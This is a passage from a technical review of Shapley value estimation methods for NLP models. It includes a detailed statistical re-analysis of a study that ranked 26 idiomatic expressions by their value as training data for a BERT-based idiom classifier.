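Pairing separates the odd part from the even part in the regression, so the even part no longer adds noise. If no interaction involves more than two players, paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact values once it has enough pairs. According to *PolySHAP* (2026), no other refinement of KernelSHAP improves its accuracy as much. Pairing does not always help other estimators, though. *Adalina* (2026) proves that pairing reduces the error of its own estimator only if the product of the two scores in a pair is positive on average. Otherwise, pairing can increase the error.

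### How stable the estimates are for BERT

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on a BERT classifier fine-tuned to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. They computed token values for 500 reviews with five random seeds, changing only the sample, and compared the resulting rankings.

| Estimator | Rank correlation between seeds | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
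| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

With 200 coalitions, a common setting in the literature, two runs agreed on about one of the five most important tokens. A study that used such values to argue that BERT relies on verbs or prepositions could reach a different conclusion with another random seed. Runs were already much less stable for texts of 20 tokens than for shorter ones. Part of the reason is that the regression has more unknowns than equations if a text has more tokens than the sample has coalitions.

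The 25 in the last row is a number of orders. Each order requires a separate score for every token, so permutation sampling took longer than KernelSHAP with 8,000 coalitions. Permutation sampling ranked the full set of tokens in a review more consistently, but KernelSHAP was slightly more consistent about the top five. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the rank correlations were almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.76, and KernelSHAP was faster.

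The ranking of Shapley values can change between runs even when the mean squared difference is small. KernelSHAP with 25 coalitions had a difference that rounds to 0.00 but the worst rank correlation in the table, probably because values close to zero can change rank without changing much in size.

### What recent work recommends for text

Newer estimators are more accurate than either method with the same number of scores. Fumagalli and colleagues compared them on a text with 14 players, classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using 1,440 scores. Permutation sampling had about eight times the mean squared error of Leverage SHAP and 20 times that of RegressionMSR. Leverage SHAP is a regression like KernelSHAP, but draws coalitions according to how strongly each can influence the fit. RegressionMSR trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the scores, calculates the trees'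 Shapley values exactly, and then uses the sampled scores to correct for the trees' errors. Their own method, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part of the worth, including important interactions. It had the best average rank over eight data sets but came second to RegressionMSR on the text.

In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), Leverage SHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP is largest when there are many players relative to the number of scores, or when the estimates are noisy. Both conditions are common when researchers retrain a classifier for each coalition.

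All these methods fix their rule for choosing coalitions before any scores are computed. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a statistical model to the scores so far and chooses the next pair of coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Across 14 data sets, it was the most accurate of seven estimators on average. On a 14-player text from a film-review data set, its average rank was 2.9 with 256 scores and 1.7 with 8,192.

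Choosing the coalitions takes time, so the method is worthwhile only if each score is slow to compute. Given the same total time, it beat the other methods when a score took 0.1 seconds or more, but not when it took 0.01 seconds. A BERT classifier takes about 0.02 seconds per text, which is between those two times. Retraining takes much longer than 0.1 seconds, but Rundel and colleagues only simulated it by adding assumed times of up to ten seconds per score. Their data sets all concerned individual predictions by trained models, so the experiments do not cover the random variation that retraining adds to the scores.

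Sampling is hardly necessary for a text with 14 players, because evaluating all 16,384 coalitions takes about five and a half minutes at 0.02 seconds each. Using words or phrases as players instead of tokens can bring a short sentence within this range. For longer sentences, the benchmarks support using RegressionMSR, OddSHAP or a paired regression instead of plain permutation sampling, but they provide little evidence about texts with hundreds of tokens. Mosca and colleagues recommend hierarchical methods for long texts. One of them, HEDGE, repeatedly splits the text where the parts interact least and gives each phrase a value. Another is SHAP's partition method, which has the drawback of computing Owen values instead of Shapley values.

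### Training a model to predict the values

Yang and colleagues propose amortized estimation, which does most of the computation in advance. They first computed token values for many texts by permutation sampling with 25 orders. They then trained a second BERT to predict these values, using a linear layer that turns each token's vector into a single number. For a new text, this model produces all the values in under 50 milliseconds, without running the original classifier on any masked text.

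Its predictions for Yelp reviews had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the values from permutation sampling, compared with 0.24 for KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions and 0.51 with 2,000. On the sentence-pair task, its correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.60 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions.

The method assumes that the same kinds of words matter in many texts, so it can't learn from a study with a single set of players, such as 26 training idioms. It also saves computing time only when the set of texts is large. About 5,000 reviews were enough for good performance, but computing their values takes more than ten days on one graphics processor. Researchers studying a few thousand sentences could use that time to compute the sentences' values directly.

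A model trained to predict Shapley values always gives the same values for the same text, but it can also repeat the same mistake, which is a further risk for linguistic claims. If it learns that adjectives usually matter in reviews, it may give a high value to an adjective that the classifier ignored. A researcher averaging the values by part of speech would then partly be measuring this generalisation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can miss important rare words, and suggest correcting its predictions with a few random orders. With two orders, this raised the correlation on Yelp to 0.64, against 0.52 for two orders alone. With five, the advantage was smaller (0.71 against 0.69).

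### Drawing coalitions uniformly gives the Banzhaf value

It might seem simpler to toss a coin for every other player, score the resulting coalition with and without player $i$, and average the differences. With enough draws, this gives the Banzhaf value:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In the example with "blew", "whistle" and "on", the score rose by 0.6 only when all three words were present, so each word had a Shapley value of 0.20. Each word's Banzhaf value is 0.15, because the word adds 0.6 to only one of the four coalitions that the other two words can form. The three Banzhaf values sum to 0.45, which is 0.15 less than the full 0.6, and further sampling will not remove this difference.

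An interaction effect of size $c$ among $k$ players adds $c/k$ to each player's Shapley value and $c/2^{k-1}$ to each player's Banzhaf value. These amounts differ only when three or more players interact, so both methods give 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10 in the example with three idioms, where players interact only in pairs. With 26 players, about 96% of coalitions drawn by coin toss contain between 8 and 17 of the other 25 players, but the Shapley value gives those sizes only 38% of the weight. To estimate Shapley values from separate coalitions, a researcher can draw a size from 0 to $n-1$, each with equal probability, and then draw a random coalition of that size from the other players.

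In *Game-theoretic Vocabulary Selection via the Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Patel, Garnelo and colleagues (2021) used the Shapley and Banzhaf values to choose a small vocabulary for text classifiers. The players are words, and the worth of a set of words is the performance of a classifier trained with all other words replaced by an unknown-word token. For each word, they drew random orderings of the vocabulary for the Shapley value or random sets of words for the Banzhaf value, and trained two classifiers per draw, one with the word and one without.

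To reduce the computation, they first narrowed the vocabulary, for example to the 1,000 most frequent words, and used logistic regression instead of a neural network. They then tested the selected words with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. The table shows its accuracy with 750 words.

| Data set | Task | Frequency | TF-IDF | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences | 80.3 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.9 |
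| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| SNLI | Inference between sentences | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| QQP | Duplicate questions | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| AG News | News topic | 78.5 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of reviews | 83.9 | 84.5 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

TF-IDF is a standard weighting that gives more weight to words concentrated in few documents. Both game-theoretic methods beat TF-IDF and plain frequency on every data set, most clearly on the two sentiment tasks. The gain on CoLA was small, perhaps because the logistic regression treated each sentence as an unordered set of words, and grammaticality depends heavily on word order.

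Shapley and Banzhaf performed almost equally well, yet they shared fewer than 70 of their top 100 words. Their different weights may contribute to this, but sampling error could account for much of the difference, since Patel and colleagues report neither the number of draws nor how closely two runs of the same method agree. The result shows that quite different word lists can give a classifier similar accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about reading linguistic meaning into any one list.

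### What a study should report

The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the sampling strategy, the number of samples, the random seeds, variance estimates and, where feasible, evidence of convergence. The number of samples is meaningful only if it is clear whether it counts orderings or coalitions, since 25 orderings of the tokens in a 200-token text involve about 5,000 coalitions.

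For permutation sampling, the standard error of a value is the standard deviation of the player's marginal contributions divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Suppose a researcher draws 100 orders of the three idioms, and a comes before b in 52 of them. Idiom a then adds 0.20 in 52 orders and 0.02 in 48, so its estimated value is

$$\hat\phi_a = \frac{52 \times 0.20 + 48 \times 0.02}{100} = 0.1136$$

The standard deviation of the 100 contributions is 0.090, so the standard error is $0.090/\sqrt{100} = 0.009$. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.096 to 0.131. It contains a's true value, 0.11, but also c's value, 0.10, so 100 orders are too few to show that a is worth more than c. The researcher would need about 324 orders for the true difference of 0.01 to be twice its standard error.

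When comparing two players, the standard error should be calculated from the difference between their contributions within each order. Idioms a and b overlap, so whenever one adds a lot, the other adds little. The standard error of their difference is 0.018, while treating the two estimates as independent would give 0.013. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences, which needs a separate estimate.

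KernelSHAP estimates all values jointly, so this formula does not apply. A common solution is the bootstrap, which resamples the coalitions many times, repeats the regression each time, and measures how much the values vary. If the coalitions are paired, each pair should stay together. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) develops bootstrap methods for samples in which no coalition occurs twice. An ordinary bootstrap does not account for the fact that the error in such samples must fall to zero once they include every coalition.

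Researchers can check any estimation method by repeating the whole estimate with several seeds. They can then report the rank correlation between runs and the overlap among the top players, as Yang and colleagues did. If the linguistic claim is about an average over many sentences, they should also compare that average between seeds, because it can be stable even when the values for single sentences are not.

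A study should also report whether the values sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, but for some methods a correct sum is not evidence of accuracy. In permutation sampling, the contributions in every order add up to the right total, and KernelSHAP imposes the total as a constraint. The estimates of 0.20, 0.02 and 0.10 from three orders are badly wrong but still sum to the correct total of 0.32. For these methods, a wrong total points to a programming error.

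Structured sampling and amortized estimation do not guarantee that the estimated values sum to the correct total, so a discrepancy is a sign of estimation error. In a small example by van Campen and colleagues, the true values sum to 10 and the structured estimates to 11.67. Such a gap should close with more draws. If an estimate settles at the wrong figure, such as 0.45 instead of 0.6, the sampling scheme is estimating something other than the Shapley value.

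## Training expressions as players: the idiom study

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues first estimated a Shapley value for each of 26 expressions, which measures how much the expression contributes as training data for the idiom classifier. They then compared these values with properties of the expressions, such as how fixed their form is and which topics they occur with. The comparison depends on the values being accurate, and the article's tables contain enough detail to check them.

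### The sentences and their labels

The sentences come from a public data set of English expressions that consist of a verb and its direct object. Cook, Fazly and Stevenson (*The VNC-Tokens Dataset*) built it by searching the British National Corpus for 53 such expressions and keeping at most about 100 sentences for each, 2,984 in total. Two of the three researchers labelled every sentence as idiomatic, literal or unknown. They read each sentence without its surrounding text, which is the main reason 413 were labelled unknown.

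The two annotators agreed on 88% of the labels before they discussed the rest. Some labels depend on how one separates idiomatic from literal use. "Hit the road" is an idiom when marchers set off at dawn, but Cook and colleagues counted it as literal when a driver reaches the road at the end of a track.

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues left out sentences labelled unknown and every expression with fewer than five idiomatic or five literal examples. By Cook and colleagues' counts, 26 expressions remain. They have 1,234 sentences in total, ranging from 14 for "make hit" to 97 for "take root". The share of idiomatic sentences also varies a lot. "See star" (as in "see stars") has five idiomatic sentences and 56 literal ones, while "find foot" is idiomatic in 91% of cases.

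### The classifier

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues trained a small network on BERT's averaged final-layer vectors. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and a single output unit that gives the probability that the sentence is idiomatic. Training took at most 200 passes through the data.

The final layer is not the best one for this task. In *Topic Aware Probing*, a later study of the same data set, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) trained a similar network on each of BERT's 12 layers. On sentences from topics absent from the training data, the network had an AUC of 0.77 with the eighth layer and 0.73 with the last. The Shapley values describe how useful an expression is for a classifier on final-layer vectors, and the ranking of expressions might be different for another layer.

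Before computing Shapley values, Nedumpozhimana and colleagues compared BERT with Skip-Thought, an older method for turning sentences into vectors, on 28 expressions. Salton, Ross and Kelleher (2016), in *Idiom Token Classification using Sentential Distributed Semantics*, had used Skip-Thought with a linear classifier for the same task. In the "seen" condition, the training and test sets had the same expressions in different sentences. In the "unseen" condition, the researchers held out six random expressions, trained on the other 22, and repeated this 50 times.

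| Classifier | Seen idioms, macro F1 | Seen idioms, micro F1 | Unseen idioms, macro F1 | Unseen idioms, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one hidden layer | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Skip-Thought, one hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Skip-Thought, linear | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Macro F1 is the mean of the scores for each expression, and micro F1 pools all the sentences. BERT's lead in macro F1 grows from 0.03 on seen idioms to 0.07 on unseen ones, so its vectors contain something about idiomatic use that carries over between expressions. The Shapley values are meant to explain this ability.

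Labeling every sentence idiomatic gives an F1 of about 0.76. On unseen idioms, Skip-Thought scores only 0.03 or 0.04 above that baseline, and BERT scores about 0.09 above it. Skip-Thought is also a fairly weak comparison, since King and Cook (2018) found that simply averaging word vectors that ignore context works as well or better on unseen idioms.

### The game and its values

The players are the 26 expressions, and the worth of a coalition is the AUC that a classifier trained on its expressions achieves on held-out sentences. The researchers measured this with five-fold cross-validation. They split the sentences into five parts with similar proportions of idiomatic and literal uses, and used each part once as the test set.

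For each expression and fold, the article describes drawing two random combinations that include the expression, then removing it from each. This gives two classifiers trained with the expression and two without. The estimate for that fold is the difference between the two pairs' average AUCs, and the final value is the mean over the five folds. Training four classifiers per fold for each of the 26 expressions requires 520 models.

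To help interpret the Shapley values, Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also trained a classifier on each expression alone. They tested each classifier on all 26 expressions, on the other 25, and on held-out sentences with the same expression. To measure how easy each expression is to predict, they trained a classifier on all 26 and tested it on each one separately. The table shows eight of the expressions and the correlation of each column with the Shapley values across all 26.

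| Expression | Shapley value | Trained alone, tested on all | Trained alone, tested on the others | Trained alone, tested on itself | Ease of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blow whistle | 0.0534 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| pull plug | 0.0466 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| hit wall | 0.0458 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| hold fire | 0.0401 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| make pile | 0.0346 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
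| make face | 0.0288 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| lose head | 0.0209 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| see star | 0.0201 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| **Correlation with Shapley value** | | **0.90** | **0.86** | **0.23** | **0.72** |

Training on "see star", for example, does little to help the classifier with other expressions. A classifier trained only on "see star" almost perfectly distinguishes seeing stars in the sky from seeing stars after a blow to the head, but it does slightly worse than chance on the other 25 expressions.

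Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude from the correlations of 0.86 and 0.23 that the Shapley value reflects how much an expression helps with other idioms rather than with itself. This is true, but it follows largely from the study's design. The test sentences cover all 26 expressions, and even the most frequent, "take root", accounts for only 8% of them, so an expression's effect on its own sentences can hardly change the overall AUC. For the same reason, the correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 come from two nearly identical measurements and shouldn't count as separate findings.

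The scores on the same expression also vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, since 18 of the 26 are at least 0.95. Some scores are very coarse. For example, "make hit" has five idiomatic sentences, so each test fold contains one, and the AUC for that fold depends only on where the classifier ranks it among one or two literal sentences.

Doubtful labels could explain the correlation of 0.72 between an expression's value and how easy it is to predict, because they make its sentences both poor training material and hard to predict. "Lose head" is the hardest expression to predict and has the second-lowest value, and the annotators marked a third of its sentences as unknown. Its remaining labels may be less reliable than those of "blow whistle", where only three of 81 sentences were unknown.

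### What the values imply about the empty coalition

None of the calculations from here on appear in the article. They use only its published table.

The 26 values sum to 0.9355. By efficiency, this sum should equal the AUC after training on all 26 expressions minus the worth of the empty coalition. If the empty coalition had a worth of 0.50, which is chance level, the full set would need an AUC of 1.44, above the maximum of 1. A worth of 0 would give the full set an AUC of about 0.94, which is plausible because the average ease of prediction over the 26 expressions is 0.92. The values therefore appear to be based on raw AUC scores, with the worth of the empty coalition set to 0. Estimates from structured sampling need not sum to the exact total, but a worth of 0.50 would require a sampling error of more than 0.4, which is very large relative to these values.

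Chance is the better zero point here. When Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher replaced the sentence vectors with random numbers, their classifier had an AUC of 0.50 on the idiom data. Moving the empty coalition from 0 to 0.50 lowers every value by 0.50/26 = 0.0192:

| Expression | Published value | Value with the empty coalition at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| blow whistle | 0.0534 | 0.0342 |
| pull plug | 0.0466 | 0.0274 |
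| make face | 0.0288 | 0.0096 |
| lose head | 0.0209 | 0.0017 |
| see star | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |

The shift does not change the ranking or the correlations, but it does change how individual values should be read. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues interpret the value of 0.0201 for "see star" as a contribution of 2% AUC to overall performance. After the correction, "see star" contributes almost nothing. In the published figures, "blow whistle" appears 2.7 times as valuable as "see star", but the corrected ratio is about 40. That ratio is unreliable because the corrected value for "see star" is so close to zero. It is safer to say that "see star" and "lose head" have no clear value as training data.

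### How much of the 0.90 is built in

An expression's solo AUC contributes to its Shapley value through the orders in which the expression joins first. With the empty coalition's worth set to 0, this contribution is the solo AUC divided by 26. Subtracting it from the published value leaves the part that comes from joining other expressions, and that part doesn't depend on the empty coalition's worth.

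| Expression | Published value | From joining first | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| blow whistle | 0.0534 | 0.0319 | 0.0215 |
| hold fire | 0.0401 | 0.0318 | 0.0083 |
| find foot | 0.0374 | 0.0268 | 0.0106 |
| make pile | 0.0346 | 0.0299 | 0.0047 |
| make face | 0.0288 | 0.0225 | 0.0063 |
| lose head | 0.0209 | 0.0232 | −0.0023 |
| see star | 0.0201 | 0.0207 | −0.0006 |
| **Sum over all 26** | **0.9355** | **0.7214** | **0.2141** |

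About 77% of the published total comes from cases where an expression joins first. If the empty coalition is scored at 0.50, the share is still 51%. A high correlation between the Shapley values and the solo scores is therefore partly due to the solo scores being included in the Shapley values.

The remainder still has a correlation of 0.77 with the solo scores, so expressions that are useful alone also tend to add more to other expressions, though less regularly than one would expect from the 0.90. "Make pile" has the eighth-best solo score but only the 21st-largest remainder. "Make face" has the second-worst solo score, yet adds slightly more than "make pile" when other expressions are already present. "Lose head" and "see star" have negative remainders, which would mean adding them to other training data lowers the AUC a little on average. Sampling error could easily account for differences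 of this size.

### Whether ten draws could give these values

Each expression gets ten draws, two in each of five folds. If each draw came from an independent random joining order, an expression would have a $(25/26)^{10}$, or 68%, chance of never joining first. The values of about 18 of the 26 expressions would then include only contributions made after other expressions had joined. These contributions are small, because the average solo AUC is 0.72 and even a perfect classifier could gain only 0.28 over the remaining 25 steps, an average of 0.011 per step.

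The other eight or so expressions would join first at least once. With the empty coalition at 0, joining first once adds a tenth of an expression's solo AUC to its value, which is 0.083 for "blow whistle" and 0.054 even for "see star". The values should therefore fall into two clusters, one around 0.01 and one above 0.05, but all 26 lie between 0.020 and 0.053. The standard error of each value would also be about 0.043, while the standard deviation of the published values is only 0.008.

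The article could also mean that every combination of the other expressions is equally likely, so each of them is included with probability one half. The empty coalition would then almost never occur, and the values would probably average less than 0.01 instead of 0.036.

The published values look much more like the result of full structured sampling, in which each expression takes every position in the order equally often. Each expression's contribution when it joins first then has a weight of exactly 1/26, which removes the largest source of random variation. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues say they used structured sampling, but this requires a multiple of 26 orders per expression, and they don't explain how two draws per fold cover 26 positions. They may mean two orders for each position, which would require 13,520 scores instead of 520, although many coalitions might recur and not need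 retraining.

The article also does not report how the researchers scored the empty coalition, which random starting weights they used, or how much the values vary between runs or folds. The starting weights matter because each marginal contribution is a difference between two separately trained networks. Once several expressions are in the training set, the true contribution of one more is often below 0.01, and a different random start could change the AUC by a similar amount. The code is public, so a reader could check the sampling scheme and repeat the estimate with other seeds.

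For now, small differences between the values deserve little weight. Nine expressions, from "have word" at 0.0335 to "take root" at 0.0359, lie within 0.0024 of each other, and their order could well be due to chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is more credible, because it also appears in the solo scores, which don't involve sampling coalitions.

### Do interactions between expressions matter?

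Nedumpozhimana and colleagues infer from the correlation of 0.90 between Shapley values and solo scores that a group's strength comes mainly from its individual members and not from interactions. They argue that the two measures would agree less closely if weak expressions became useful in combination. To build a good classifier, one should therefore choose expressions that perform well alone.

But the reported scores imply very large interactions. Without interactions, each expression would add as much to a large training set as it adds to an empty one. The gains over 0.50 from training on each expression alone sum to 5.76, so training on all 26 would give an AUC of 6.26. The actual AUC is about 0.94, because the classifier learns mostly the same things from different expressions. "Blow whistle" raises the AUC by 0.33 when it is the only expression, but its corrected Shapley value is 0.034,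 about a tenth of that. Some overlap is unavoidable because AUC cannot exceed 1, but an expression's contribution still depends heavily on what else is in the training data.

The correlation can be high despite this much interaction because overlap can shrink all the contributions without changing their order. Suppose the AUC starts at 0.50 and each of three idioms closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to 1. Idiom a closes 50% of it, b 40% and c 20%.

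| Idiom | AUC alone | Gain when joining first | Gain when joining last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.182 |
| b | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.137 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.062 |

The correlation between the solo scores and the Shapley values is 0.999. However, the three solo gains sum to 0.55, which is more than the 0.38 gained with all three idioms together.

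This example belongs to a general class in which the worth of a coalition is an increasing function of a sum of weights:

$$v(S) = g\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\Bigr)$$

A player with a larger weight always adds at least as much to a given coalition as a player with a smaller one, so the solo scores and the Shapley values rank the players in the same order. If $g$ is a straight line, there are no interactions. If $g$ flattens out, as it does when a classifier approaches its best possible score, there can be substantial overlap. According to *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), validation accuracy approximately follows this pattern when a data set mixes normal and corrupted examples.

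Choosing expressions with good solo scores may still be good practical advice, even though the argument for it fails. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves that for any worth of this form, the $k$ players with the highest Shapley values make up the best coalition of size $k$. If the idiom classifier roughly fits this form, choosing the individually strongest expressions is sensible despite the overlap. It is a poor strategy if two strong expressions duplicate each other much more than they duplicate the rest, as a and b did in the earlier example with three idioms.

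The Shapley values cannot distinguish these cases, because each one averages over all partners. An expression that helps greatly with some partners and does harm with others may have the same value as one that always helps a little. A direct test would train on every pair of expressions and compute $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + 0.50$. A result well above zero would mean that the two expressions help more together than separately, and a result well below zero would mean that they duplicate each other. There are 325 pairs, so with five folds the test requires 1,625 training runs. Each run takes under two minutes on the laptop that Nedumpozhimana and colleagues used, so the test would take just over two days at most.

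## From useful expressions to linguistic properties

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues wanted to know why some expressions make better training data than others, so they correlated the 26 Shapley values with properties of the expressions. If the expressions with the most rigid syntax had the highest values, for example, the classifier would seem to learn something about syntax from them.

Even if the Shapley values are accurate, this inference can miss information that helps with only one expression, because an expression's Shapley value mostly reflects how much it helps with the others. The two uses of "take root" differ in topic more than those of any other expression, presumably because the literal use is about plants. A classifier trained on "take root" alone has an AUC of 0.94 on new sentences with that expression, but only 0.70 on sentences with the other 25. Topic may well be what separates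 the two uses, but it adds little to the Shapley value of "take root".

### Measuring fixedness and topic

Fixedness measures how strongly a verb and its object resist variation. Fazly, Cook and Stevenson (2009), in *Unsupervised Type and Token Identification of Idiomatic Expressions*, developed it to tell idioms such as "shoot the breeze" (to chat) from literal phrases. Changing a word, as in "shoot the wind", destroys the idiomatic meaning, and changing the syntax, as in "the breeze was shot", usually does too.

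The lexical part of the measure starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a verb $v$ and a noun $n$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(v,n) = \log\frac{P(v,n)}{P(v)\,P(n)}$$

A thesaurus then supplies 50 variants in which a similar word replaces either the verb or the noun. For "spill beans", these include "pour beans" and "spill corn". Lexical fixedness is the difference between the PMI of the original pair and the mean PMI of the pair and its variants, divided by the standard deviation of those PMIs. If a pair has a PMI of 6 and its four variants have PMIs of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean of all five is 2, the standard deviation is 2.35 and the lexical fixedness is 1.71.

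For the syntactic part, Fazly and colleagues defined 11 patterns that differ in voice, in the determiner and in whether the noun is singular or plural. They compared how often a pair occurs in each pattern $t$ with how often verb–object pairs in general do, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{Fixedness}_{\text{syn}}(v,n) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid v,n)\,\log\frac{P(t \mid v,n)}{P(t)}$$

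Suppose there were only two patterns, and pairs in general used them 20% and 80% of the time. A pair with the same percentages would score 0, while a pair that used the rarer pattern 90% of the time would score 1.15 (with natural logarithms). Overall fixedness rescales both parts to run from 0 to 1, then weights the syntactic part by 0.6 and the lexical part by 0.4.

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues used this overall score, but they describe the lexical part as the PMI of the verb and noun, with no comparison to variants. That may only be loose wording, but if they did calculate it that way, they used a weaker measure. When Fazly and colleagues tried to separate 100 idioms from 100 literal pairs, plain PMI classified 63% correctly, compared with 68% for lexical fixedness and 71% for syntactic fixedness.

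Overall fixedness is a poor test of whether the classifier relies on syntax, because it combines wording and syntax in a single number. It also describes all uses of an expression together, whereas the classifier has to separate idiomatic from literal uses. The lexical part is especially remote from the task, because every sentence for an expression contains the same verb and noun, never a variant such as "shoot the wind".

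The two topic measures use latent semantic indexing (LSI), which treats groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts as topics. Topic similarity is the inverse of the KL divergence between the topics of an expression's sentences and the topics of the whole data set. An expression has high topic similarity if its sentences cover roughly the same range of topics as all 26 expressions together. Topic divergence is the KL divergence between the topics of an expression's idiomatic sentences and those of its literal ones. KL divergence requires probabilities, but LSI weights can be negative, and Nedumpozhimana and colleagues don't explain how they converted them.

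### What 26 expressions can show

The table gives the published correlations with the Shapley values. The 95% intervals are not in the article.

| Property | Expressions | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic similarity | 26 | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.64 |
| Fixedness | 24 | 0.20 | −0.22 to 0.56 |
| Number of sentences | 26 | 0.17 | −0.23 to 0.52 |
| Share of idiomatic sentences | 26 | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.41 |
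| Topic divergence | 26 | −0.10 | −0.47 to 0.30 |

With $n$ expressions, a correlation reaches the 5% significance level if it exceeds $t/\sqrt{t^2+n-2}$, where $t$ is the critical value of the t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. This threshold is about 0.39 for 26 expressions and about 0.40 for fixedness, because "blow whistle" and "take root" have no fixedness score. None of the five correlations exceeds its threshold.

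The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For topic similarity, $z$ is 0.350 and the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{23} = 0.409$. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives −0.06 and 0.64, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues call the correlation of 0.34 "significantly better" than the 0.20 for fixedness. However, they report no test, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely.

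The largest correlation, 0.34, is weaker evidence of a relationship because five properties were tested. If all five were unrelated to the Shapley values and to one another, there would still be a 39% chance of getting a correlation at least that far from zero. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, raises the threshold for significance to about 0.50.

A weak correlation is not evidence that a property is irrelevant, because random error in the Shapley values pulls every correlation towards zero and the study has little power. A researcher would need about 66 expressions for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.34. The full collection by Cook and colleagues has only 53, and many of those have too few literal or idiomatic examples to use.

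The published table also shows how much each result depends on single expressions. The correlation for topic similarity falls from 0.34 to 0.26 without "pull plug" and rises to 0.43 without "take root", enough to pass the uncorrected threshold. "Take root" has by far the highest topic similarity but only an average Shapley value. Topic similarity and fixedness can be compared more fairly on the 24 expressions that have a fixedness score. On these, fixedness has a correlation of 0.20 and topic similarity 0.44, which is stronger than the published 0.34 but still below the corrected threshold.

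Only one expression, "blow whistle", supports the suggestion by Nedumpozhimana and colleagues that, if anything, expressions with similar topics in both uses are more useful. It has the highest Shapley value and the second-lowest topic divergence, and leaving it out changes the correlation between the two measures from −0.10 to 0.02.

### Confounding

An expression's topic similarity depends partly on how many sentences it has. An expression with 97 sentences makes up 8% of the data set, so its topics are bound to resemble those of the whole set more than the topics of an expression with 14 sentences do. A larger sample also gives a smoother estimate of the topics, which tends to lower the KL divergence. In the published table, topic similarity has a correlation of 0.54 with the number of sentences and 0.34 with the Shapley values. Controlling for the number of sentences reduces the second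 correlation to 0.29.

One could remove this problem by drawing the same number of sentences for every expression, say 14, and repeating the draw many times. It would also help to compare each expression with the other 25 instead of with a data set that includes it.

Other differences between the expressions are harder to control. Some have less reliable labels, as "lose head" probably does. Some may be more common in BERT's pretraining text, which could make their sentence vectors more informative. With 26 data points, a regression that included all of these factors would be very unstable. The expressions also come from a corpus, so a researcher cannot change the fixedness of "blow the whistle" while keeping everything else the same.

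### Choosing training expressions by rank

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues also tested the ranking in practice. They divided the 26 expressions into five groups, held one group out for testing, and chose the best $k$ of the remaining 20 or 21 by some criterion. They trained a classifier on all sentences with those $k$ expressions and measured its AUC on the sentences with held-out expressions. They repeated this for every group, for different values of $k$ and for ten divisions into groups, then plotted the average AUC against $k$. A larger area under this curve means the criterion ranks good training expressions higher.

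| Criterion | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | 16.83 |
| Fixedness | 16.73 |
| Topic similarity | 16.60 |
| Topic divergence | 16.39 |
| Random order | 16.26 |
| Number of sentences | 16.21 |

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.87 on unseen expressions when trained on the seven expressions with the highest Shapley values. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues consider these seven enough for the classifier to generalise.

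The differences are small. Averaged over the roughly 20 values of $k$ on each curve, the Shapley order leads random order by about 0.03 in AUC and fixedness by about 0.005. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues don't report how much the areas vary between the ten repetitions, so it is unclear which differences would hold for another set of divisions.

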